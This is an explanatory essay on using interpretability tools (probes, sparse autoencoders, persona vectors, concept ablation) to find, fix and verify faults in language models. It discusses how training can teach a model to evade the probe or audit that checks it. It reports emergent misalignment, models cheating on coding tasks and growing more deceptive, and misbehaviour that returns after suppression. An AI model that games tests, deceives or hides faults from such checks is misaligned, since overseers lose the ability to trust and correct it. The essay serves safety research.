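# Can one interpretability tool both guide a fix and confirm that the fix worked?

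## Finding, fixing and checking a fault with one tool

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network made up of billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network produces useful text. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so when it flatters a user or invents a citation, they can't find the cause by reading its code. Interpretability is the field of research that looks for the cause inside the network. An interpretability tool is any method for describing some of a model's internal activity in terms people can understand.

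The same interpretability tool can help developers find a fault and choose or drive the *fix*, the change to training or to the model that should remove the fault. It can also supply the *check*, the measurement afterwards of whether the fault is gone. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared this cycle to medicine in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the long-run hope is a "brain scan" that would show a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Developers would use it the way a doctor scans a patient with MRI, prescribes a drug and scans again.

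Parts of the cycle of finding, fixing and checking a fault are now routine. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate what future training will do to a model.

In February 2026, Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability tools to shape training, asked in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*: if developers also use the tools during training, "doesn't that compromise their validity as an independent check?" McGrath called this a real tension and suggested training with some tools and testing with others. Amodei had already proposed, in a footnote, that developers guard interpretability like a hidden exam. Whether either proposal is needed depends on how much a second scan proves when it finds no fault.

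### Probes, features and steering directions

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. When a model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas", each layer produces a long list of them for every word or word fragment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that raw lists like these are opaque to a human reader. Every tool below extracts something readable from them.

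A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as toxicity or a false claim. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a detection if the total is above some threshold. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on the reasoning versions of those models. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that encode deception, so the direction one probe finds is rarely the only one that carries the information.

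A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few components, called *features*, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in an Anthropic model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds features without a developer having to choose a property first, so it is better suited to finding unexpected faults. But its coverage is partial. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

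A *steering direction* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. When Anthropic amplified a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is useful for diagnosis because it helps researchers tell whether a feature causes a fault or is only active when the fault appears.

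Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that a feature's activation, the projection of activations onto a steering direction and a linear probe's output can each serve as a score for how strongly a response expresses some concept. A *detector* is anything that scores a model or its output for a fault. A developer can report a detector's score, train on it, or do both.

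### Recall, precision and AUC

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 responses, and careful human readers have established that 100 of them are faulty. The counts below are invented.

| Detector's score | Faulty responses | Sound responses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 45 |
| Middle | 30 | 135 |
| Low | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are faulty. Flagging only the high scores gives a recall of 60% and a precision of 57% (60 out of 105). Flagging the middle scores too raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 33% (90 out of 270).

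*AUC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty case higher than a random sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC for this table is 0.89.

If a fix removes 90% of the faulty responses and changes nothing else, 10 faulty responses remain among 910. The detector still catches nine of them, so recall stays at 90%, and AUC stays at 0.89. Precision falls to about 5% because all 180 false alarms remain. A drop in precision after a fix is therefore not evidence that the detector has become worse, though a drop in recall or AUC may be. Measuring recall or AUC requires a way to identify faulty responses without the detector.

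### Training methods in outline

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) sorts the methods into three groups. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce that text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In preference training, they supply judgments about whole responses, which also show the model what to avoid. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the open Olmo models, describes the data as prompts with responses labelled preferred or rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on such pairs.

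In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a program that tests whether code runs, a separate network that predicts human preferences, or a probe. Lambert warns that a reward learned from preferences is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and that training can over-optimise it, so that the score keeps rising after the behaviour they want has stopped improving.

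A case from OpenAI puts these pieces together. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of GPT-4o that had gone wrong in a curious way. After fine-tuning on insecure code, or on bad advice in a single field, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the model before and after fine-tuning and, out of 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered along each of these and kept the ten with the strongest control over the misbehaviour. The strongest of all, which they named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona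 Features* (2026) reports related features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in four further models.)

The repair needed only 120 examples of secure code, and fine-tuning on them reduced the rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. The researchers had used the toxic-persona feature to diagnose the fault, but they did not use it to choose these examples or to measure the 0.1% rate, which came from a grader that judged the model's answers. If they had used the feature both to guide the fix and to check it, they would have needed to ask how far they could trust the check.

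### How much a pass proves

That worth can be written as a ratio. Let a model "pass" when the check finds no fault. Then

**strength of the check = P(pass | fixed) / P(pass | not fixed)**

The numerator is the chance that a fixed model passes, and the denominator is the chance that an unfixed one does. By Bayes' rule, when a model passes, the odds that it is fixed are multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a developer thinks a fix is 50% likely to have worked. If fixed models pass the check 95% of the time and unfixed models pass 10% of the time, a pass has a strength of 9.5 (95% divided by 10%) and raises the developer's confidence to about 90%. Now suppose the fix tends to stop the detector from firing whether or not it removes the fault, so that unfixed models pass 80% of the time while fixed models still pass 95%. The strength falls to about 1.2, and a pass raises confidence only to 54%.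 A failed check keeps more of its value, dividing the odds that the fix worked by 18 in the first case and by 4 in the second. A failure can therefore be worth acting on even when the fix has compromised the tool and a pass is only weak evidence.

Both probabilities must hold for models produced by this fix. This is the easiest step to miss, because the figures a developer has usually come from other models. A probe's AUC measures how well it ranked responses from the models used to validate it. It does not give the chance that a whole model passes while still faulty after weeks of training steered by the probe. A tool can therefore be accurate before a fix and nearly uninformative after it, even if the original validation contained no errors.

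Medicine has had this trouble with MRI. In glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, doctors inject a contrast agent that leaks out of the tumour's defective blood vessels and brightens the scan. For decades this brightening was the best imaging marker of tumour activity. But the drug bevacizumab stabilises the vessels, so less of the agent leaks out and the scan improves almost at once, even where the tumour keeps spreading in a form that does not brighten. Arevalo, Soto and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Glioblastoma Response in the Era of Bevacizumab*, estimate that this "pseudoresponse" occurs in up to 20–60% of patients on the drug. *Modified Criteria for Radiographic Response Assessment in Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* reports scan response rates of 28–63% with bevacizumab and less than 10% with other chemotherapies, but no difference in overall survival. Two large trials in newly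 diagnosed patients also found no survival gain, although patients in the comparison groups received the drug once their tumours progressed, which may have hidden some benefit.

The scanner had not changed, but the treatment acted on what it measures, which raised P(pass | not fixed). Treatment can also lower P(pass | fixed), the top line of the ratio. Radiotherapy sometimes increases the brightening in patients it is helping, who then fail a check they should pass.

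Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, that a tool's accuracy on a language model depends on how the model was made. They planted harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods, tuned so that each quirk showed up about equally often. They also made "distilled" models, which learned a quirk by training on another model's outputs. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

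If a miss counts as a pass and a model without the quirk always passes, these figures give a pass a strength of roughly 1.7 for the directly trained models (1 divided by 0.589) and 1.2 for the distilled ones (1 divided by 0.837). Both are weak, and a developer who validated the oracle on the first group would overrate it on the second. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the experiment varied how the fault was introduced rather than how it was repaired. Still, if the method of training in a quirk can change the strength of a pass this much between models that behave alike, it would be odd to assume that the method of repair has no effect.

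### Three questions inside "did the fix work?"

The word "fixed" in the ratio can mean at least three things to developers: that the behaviour has changed, that its internal cause has changed, or that the change will hold on inputs nobody has tried. The OpenAI experiments are helpful here because whether the fault was fixed depended on which meaning was used.

The repaired model almost never misbehaved on the main test, which used 44 prompts. In a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. They also repaired a second copy of the model with correct health advice instead of secure code. This copy gave malicious answers only 0.5% of the time, but it was more likely than the copy repaired with secure code to write insecure code, the habit that had first caused the broader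 misbehaviour.

The internal reading can also warn of a problem that sampled answers don't show. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic-persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared only at higher doses, by 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test although the feature was more active, and other tests found it more deceptive. Low activity in the feature is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because ten features contributed to the misbehaviour in different ways, and a developer who rechecks one of them has checked only one cause. Steering along "toxic persona" produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors.

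A developer who looks inside the model still has to rely on a sample of inputs. Activations exist only while the model is processing something, so a reading taken on 44 prompts, like a behavioural score, is direct evidence only about those prompts. The reading may reveal somewhat more than the score about how the model handles new inputs. In the quirk experiments, the activation oracle worked from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and on directly trained models it still named the quirk in about two cases out of five.

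## Where the tool can enter training

How much a passed check proves depends on how the tool was used during the fix. If the tool only helped someone understand the fault, it had little effect on the repaired model. If it supplied the reward, the model may have been trained for thousands of steps to improve the tool's score. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists the most direct uses: putting a score in the loss or the reward, altering activations, and doing any of these while regularly retraining the tool. Including less direct uses, there are seven, which the table orders roughly by how directly training optimizes the model against the tool. *Weights* are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

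| Use | What the tool supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A description of the fault | People design a fix, and ordinary training updates the weights |
| Choosing a finished model | A score for each model | No weights; the developer keeps one model and drops the rest |
| Filtering data | A score for each training example | The dataset, then the weights |
| Reward | A score for each response | The weights, towards responses that score well |
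| Loss | A score and its gradient | The weights, along whatever path improves the score fastest |
| Editing activations | A direction to add or remove | The activations during training, and so what the weights learn |
| Refitting | A new version of the tool at intervals | The tool and the weights in turn |

Editing activations comes late in the table because it acts on the tool's own direction at every step, although it never rewards a low score.

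### Diagnosing a fault and choosing a model

When a tool is used only for diagnosis, people read its output but training does not use it. OpenAI used the toxic-persona feature this way when it repaired the misaligned GPT-4o. A later reading of that feature keeps most of its value as evidence that the fix worked, because the training did not favour models that the feature misreads. It may lose some value because fine-tuning can change how a model encodes a concept even when nobody trains on the tool, and because people who know what the tool measures may choose a fix that happens to improve its reading.

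A developer can also train several candidate models and keep the one with the lowest score on the tool. None of them was trained against the tool, but the chosen model may score low partly because the tool misses some of its faults. Its score would then make it look better than it is, and running the same tool again would do little to correct that.

### Filtering data by what it would teach

Developers can also apply the tool to the training data before training starts. Training uses each example to adjust the model's weights slightly and lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model fits its examples. To choose the adjustment, it computes a *gradient* for the example, which shows the small changes to the weights that would lower the loss fastest.

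McGrath of Goodfire took a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths and also make it always talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, McGrath scored every sparse autoencoder feature:

**score of a feature = average over tokens of (activation of the feature × inner product of its direction with the gradient)**

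The inner product is large when the feature's direction aligns with the change that training would make. The high-scoring features covered maths and pirate speech, but also "encouraging and positive language" and transitional phrases beginning with "So", neither of which anyone had meant to teach. With such a list, a developer could in principle keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. McGrath calls this a toy example and notes that paired examples with and without pirate speech might achieve the same result.

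In June 2026 Goodfire published a method for doing something similar with whole datasets, which compares preferred and rejected responses instead of taking gradients apart. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the plain account and Bhalla and colleagues the technical one. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Olmo models, and asked what DPO on it would teach Llama-3.1-8B. In the more accurate of their two versions, they

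1. ran both responses in every pair through the model, recorded which features fired, and grouped features that tend to fire together;
2. sorted the pairs by topic, using the features in both responses and ignoring which response the dataset preferred;
3. measured, within each topic, how much more often a group of features fired on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and subtracted the same difference for the rest of the dataset.

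A positive result predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept on that topic. The sorting doesn't use the preference labels, so the comparison isn't circular.

The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the trained model's responses changed (R² = 0.9). A version that started from the concepts in the prompts reached an R² of 0.58. Sparse autoencoder features supplied both the prediction and the measured outcome, so these figures are not fully independent evidence. Standard safety benchmarks provide better evidence that the predictions concern behaviour, because the model complied with more harmful requests on them after DPO. The method had traced this to pairs whose preferred response accepted a fictional excuse for a harmful request. It also found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, which people would probably not think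 to test for in advance.

The fixes worked less reliably than the predictions. Bhalla and colleagues measured formatting habits such as bold text and emojis by searching the output for strings, which requires no probe or feature. Removing those tokens from training, or subtracting a score from the reward, brought the rates closest to their levels before DPO. But filters based on linear probes for one habit also reduced the others, as if each probe detected "style" in general. For the fan fiction, filtering out matching examples did not stop DPO from amplifying the behaviour. The average drop in physics sycophancy, in which the model praises users for nonsensical physics questions, was not statistically significant.

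Interpretability tools can also be used to examine the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranked preference pairs by their link to a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels before repeating DPO. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal representations of a dataset and injected the average into a base model to see which biases appeared before any fine-tuning.

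When the tool is used only to filter the training data, training doesn't directly optimize the weights against the tool's score, so a later reading is better evidence than one taken after training on that score. However, the remaining examples all passed the tool's filter. If they still teach the model a fault, it is more likely than before filtering to be one the tool can't detect, and the tool may miss it in the trained model as it did in the data.

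### Putting the score in the reward or the loss

When the score goes into the reward, training doesn't differentiate through the tool, so it has to find improvements by sampling responses and scoring them. Goodfire has used a probe this way to reduce hallucinations, running it on a frozen copy of the model. An ordinary reward model with a linear output is itself a kind of probe on the network's last layer, as someone noted in the discussion under Nanda's post.

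Bhalla and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, subtracting a concept's score from the reward to counter the loss of safeguards. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method they tried that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The benchmarks measured the models' behavior, so the result doesn't depend on the score used in the reward. A better score from the tool would have been much weaker evidence, since the models were trained partly to improve that score.

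Putting the score in the loss gives training more information, because the gradient passes through the tool and shows how each activation should move to improve the score. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used this approach to prevent the kind of misalignment that OpenAI had studied. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, which made it misbehave on 40% of unrelated test prompts. By steering along features that had changed, they found 20 that controlled the misbehaviour. They then repeated the fine-tuning, adding a penalty whenever one of the 20 was further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model.

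With a very strong penalty, misbehaviour fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A milder penalty, tested on six training topics, cut misbehaviour by 93% on average and raised incoherence by less than three percentage points. Two language models judged the answers, using prompts that had not been used to choose the features. Separate prompts mattered because results looked better on the ones the researchers had used to choose the features. A low reading on the 20 features would have added little evidence that the fix worked, because the penalty itself forced the reading down.

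### Why a blocked concept comes back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then kept training with the penalty in place, and the misbehaviour gradually returned, even when they froze every layer after the penalised one. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model generated each new token. The fault was therefore present at that layer, apparently along directions outside the 20 features. They searched the same layer again and found more features that could steer the misbehaviour, and penalising those as well kept it lower.

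McGrath had warned of this in February 2026 when setting out a principle of "not fighting" gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly following the gradient. If a model needs a concept to fit the data, deleting one direction for that concept from the gradient will eventually fail, because training finds another way to express it. In the pirate example, a model has to produce pirate speech to predict pirate text well, so when one pirate direction is blocked, any other route to pirate speech still lowers the loss. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Goodfire's Dan Balsam, attributes this to the very high number of dimensions in a model, which leaves many routes open. McGrath and Balsam prefer to change which behaviour lowers the loss.

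Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues more precisely that gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to do well on the task. If the only way to do well is to break an intervention, the intervention has to withstand everything training can do to it. But if there is also an acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. For example, a model trained on insecure code can fit the data by learning to write vulnerable code or by becoming generally malicious. An intervention that makes the malicious character slightly harder to learn may be enough to make the model learn only to write vulnerable code.

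Nanda acknowledges some of the argument's limits, saying only that the approach "seems to somewhat work" and that further research has to test these intuitions. Nobody can reliably measure beforehand how hard the alternative is to learn. The financial-advice model had an alternative, since it kept giving bad financial advice while its wider misbehaviour was suppressed, but the wider misbehaviour still came back with more training. This suggests that an alternative good enough for a short run may not be good enough for a long one. In other cases the data may offer no clean alternative. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that physics sycophancy was hard to remove because the model's representation of it overlaps with sycophancy in general.

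The argument also concerns whether the fix works, but it doesn't settle whether the tool can still read the model afterwards. Experiments with persona vectors show that one can happen without the other.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A *persona vector* is a steering direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They prompt a model to answer questions with the trait and then with its opposite, and use a language model as a judge to discard responses that miss the target. They average the activations over each set of responses and subtract:

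**persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations with its opposite**

Subtracting the vector while a finished model runs can suppress the trait. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Lambert explains that the model can then fit the data without shifting towards the trait itself. Because the vector already puts the trait in the activations, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights, and the trait should disappear once the vector is removed.

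Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with training data full of cruel and manipulative advice. They added an "evil" vector at one layer during training, then asked the trained model 20 open-ended questions ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning on the most extreme data, the model scored 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Steering also weakened the learning of other traits. When the extreme data were written in capital letters, steering at the same strength cut the share of capitals that the model learned to produce from about 99% to 51%.

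The judge read only text, so it measured success without using the vector. The judge and the vector were not fully independent, however, because both started from a description of the same trait, and a judge had filtered the responses that produced the vector. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked the results in the same order.

Measuring the trained model with the vector would have made the result look much better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's activations lay 5.7 units further along the evil direction than the original model's, but after preventative steering they lay 7.0 units short of the original's. A developer relying on the vector alone would conclude that the steered model was less evil than the original, yet the judge still gave it a third of the maximum score for evil.

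Grant and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest why. Without steering, training on the evil data pushes activations along the vector. At the strength they used, the added vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training pushes the other way and lowers the reading, even though the reading isn't in the loss. This push accounts for only part of the protection. When the researchers deleted the gradient component along the vector, steering still protected the model, but less well. For hallucination, steering strongly reversed the push along the vector, yet the judged trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

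Other tests gave better results for hallucination. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (September 2025), Chen and Arditi, two of the inventors of persona vectors, report teaching the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its starting level, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini, and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and Grant and colleagues at only one, which may partly explain why their results differed, though they also used different training data.

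*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects that a trait score would miss. At the highest steering strength tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination score stayed at 77%, while the success rate of harmful requests on one safety benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Steering against sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%, though results on another benchmark improved slightly. General knowledge scores and coherence hardly changed. Each result comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise, but the fall from 72.3% to 4.4% is far too large to dismiss as noise.

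Steering can also damage the tool. When Bhalla and colleagues steered towards refusal during training, the refusal vector had less effect on the finished model. A vector recomputed from the finished model was also weaker, but the drop was smaller. They had steered on the preferred responses, some of which taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so the steering worked against what the data taught. More of the vector's effect was preserved when they steered on the rejected responses instead, so that the vector accounted for the refusals the data were teaching the model to avoid.

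### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept from the activations during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as deleting labelled concept directions. For a single direction *u* of length 1, each list of activations *h* becomes

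**h − (h · u)u**

which leaves everything in *h* except the part that lies along *u*. CAFT applies the same deletion to the gradients on their way back through the network. Later layers can't use the deleted directions to fit the data, and earlier layers receive no signal to strengthen them. If the data also allow a solution without the concept, training should favour it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering and other methods in nine experiments across five model families. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned. The researchers scored the text of the answers, mostly using language models. On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between learning the wanted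 trait and avoiding the unwanted one than preventative steering did, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied a good deal between experiments.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried deleting a persona direction throughout fine-tuning, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their results. When they fine-tuned a small set of added weights, deleting the persona direction reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction left it at 4.4%. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, deleting the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Steering away from the persona during training instead raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. That fits the logic of preventative steering, because if an intervention subtracts a trait the model needs to fit the data, training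 has to change the weights more to make up for it.

All of these are measurements of behaviour, separate from the deleted directions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a check that was much closer to the fix. It reports that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a recognisable trace in the difference between a model's activations before and after. The researchers deleted five such difference directions while fine-tuning three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the traces shrank only modestly. The failed check was informative even though the same kind of reading had guided the fix.

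A pass would have been harder to interpret. CAFT creates an incentive for the model to learn any remaining fault along other directions, although it does not reward a low reading along the deleted one. That reading could then be low whether the model had learned the harmless solution or had learned the fault along another direction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes leaving the concept in the activations and changing the weight gradients so that training does not link the concept to the task. That might leave more for a later check to measure.

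### Refitting the tool as training goes on

Each of these uses becomes more demanding if developers refit the tool during training. For example, they might collect new activations every 100 steps, train a new probe on them and replace the old probe with it. This helps because a fixed probe can go out of date as the model changes. Nanda expects refitting to make the fix more effective, but worries more about it than about training against a fixed probe.

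If the probe is fixed, training only has to evade one set of probe weights, and Nanda thinks developers could probably fit another probe afterwards. If developers refit the probe during training, training has to evade each new version, which puts pressure on what Nanda calls "the property of being probeable". Others disagree and argue that frequent updates could put less pressure on the model to change its representations. If Nanda is right, when a newly fitted probe detects nothing at the end, the fault could be gone, or the model could now encode it in a form this kind of probe cannot detect.

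## Choosing between fixes by the tool's score

When a developer keeps the best-scoring of several repaired models, the score can overstate how well the fix worked. The size of the overstatement depends on how the developer searched, how many models they compared and how many prompts they ran the tool on.

### Trying again until a model passes

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compared two ways of using the same test, in an example with invented numbers. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match what its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

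Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails the test, and tries another idea until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models made this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass, so half the models that pass would be aligned. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one (90% versus 10%), and that ratio holds because nothing in the training favoured models that pass.

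If the developer instead puts the test into the loss and penalises failure, the outcome depends on how easily a model can get around the test. MacDermott assumed that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still misaligned. Training would probably make that change. Almost every model would then pass, the strength would fall to about 1, and the share of aligned models would stay at 10%. The 50% follows from the set-up by arithmetic, but MacDermott offered the 10% only as the likely outcome, since nobody can be sure how a penalty affects training.

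He compared this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works well, but if a poster announces the sentence in advance, most of the people who can translate it will have looked it up.

Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so a developer who resamples trains five or six models for each one kept. That may be impractical for a whole training run, but it takes little compute for a fix as small as the 120 examples OpenAI used to repair GPT-4o. MacDermott also conceded that the starting numbers could be much worse. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

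### When the ideas succeed or fail together

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. One objection to MacDermott was that they probably don't, because alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will.

In the extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a failure is now evidence against all the remaining ideas. One failure followed by a pass brings the chance back to 10%, and two failures followed by a pass bring it to about 1%. If developers keep trying ideas until a model passes, only 10% of the models they end up with will be aligned, which is no better than penalising failure in training.

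Even if none of the fixes works, each model has a 10% chance of passing the tool's check, so the chance that at least one of ten models passes is 65%. Any report of a pass should therefore include the number of failed attempts.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a real plan of this kind. Developers audit a partly trained model by several methods, including interpretability. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind the fine-tuning, change it and train again, repeating this until the audits find nothing. Evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed cheating on coding tasks, and developers partly reduced it by adjusting the fine-tuning. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that each loop applies "a bit of selection pressure against our bumpers". It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of every listed audit might run the loop thousands of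 times safely, while one with only two or three audits could be unlucky within a handful of loops. Neither figure is based on measurement. For a long series of loops, the plan is to add new audits late in the process. This is sound because the earlier choices can't have favoured models that evade an audit nobody had yet run.

A reply to MacDermott argued that keeping a test out of training is not always the better policy. Training on the test can change both the share of aligned models and the strength of a pass. If it raises the share from 10% to 30% but cuts the strength from 9 to 3, a model that passes is aligned 56% of the time, slightly better than the 50% with resampling. If the strength falls to 1, training on the test is better only if it raises the share above 50%.

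The reply gave reasons why the share might rise. For instance, a weak model early in training may be unable to fake a pass, so pressure to pass could shape its aims before it learns to fake. The reply also noted that a developer who can afford only one run gains little from a test that can only be used to reject it. These are fair points, but without measurements of either quantity, they don't settle which policy works better on real models. They do show that a policy can make a model more likely to be fixed while making its pass weaker evidence that it was.

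### How much the best of ten overstates

In MacDermott's example, the developer accepts the first model that scores above a threshold. He noted that real developers instead use earlier scores to guide their next attempt, and usually want the highest score they can get. Taking the highest score introduces a bias that statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

Suppose ten fixes work equally well, and each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of *s*. The highest of the ten scores will then exceed the true value by 1.54*s* on average. This overstatement grows slowly with the number of fixes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03*s* for four candidates and 1.77*s* for sixteen.

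For example, suppose the true rate at which a probe flags responses is 20% after each of the ten fixes. If each fix is tested on 100 prompts, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the fix with the lowest measured rate will appear to have cut the rate to about 14%. With 1,600 prompts, the standard deviation is 1 point and the lowest measured rate will be about 18.5%.

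The errors are rarely fully independent, because candidate fixes usually start from the same model and developers score them on the same prompts. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which fix wins. If the errors of any two fixes have a correlation of *r*, the winner's overstatement is √(1 − *r*) times as large as it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) makes this point about public rankings of language models, where a company may privately test many versions and submit the best. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. Outsiders see one score and don't know how many versions competed or how similar they were, so no fixed correction works. A developer choosing between fixes knows both if someone keeps the discarded scores.

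Measured overstatements range from trivial to very large. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification tasks and maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of test items. Every round used the same items. With 16 items, the final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

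Leaderboards of finished models show smaller effects because they use more tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, while the median new record in 2025 beat the previous one by 0.8 points. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that submitting several copies of the same model was enough to gain an advantage.

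Xu and colleagues add that keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from sampling noise. That limits Amodei's proposal to guard interpretability like a hidden exam. Keeping the exam out of training prevents the model from learning the answers, but a developer who tests ten models and reports the best score will still overstate that model's performance.

### What fresh prompts remove

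The obvious remedy is to score the winner again on new prompts. This works for sampling noise, but the score contains a second kind of error:

**score = true effect of the fix + the tool's error on that model + sampling noise**

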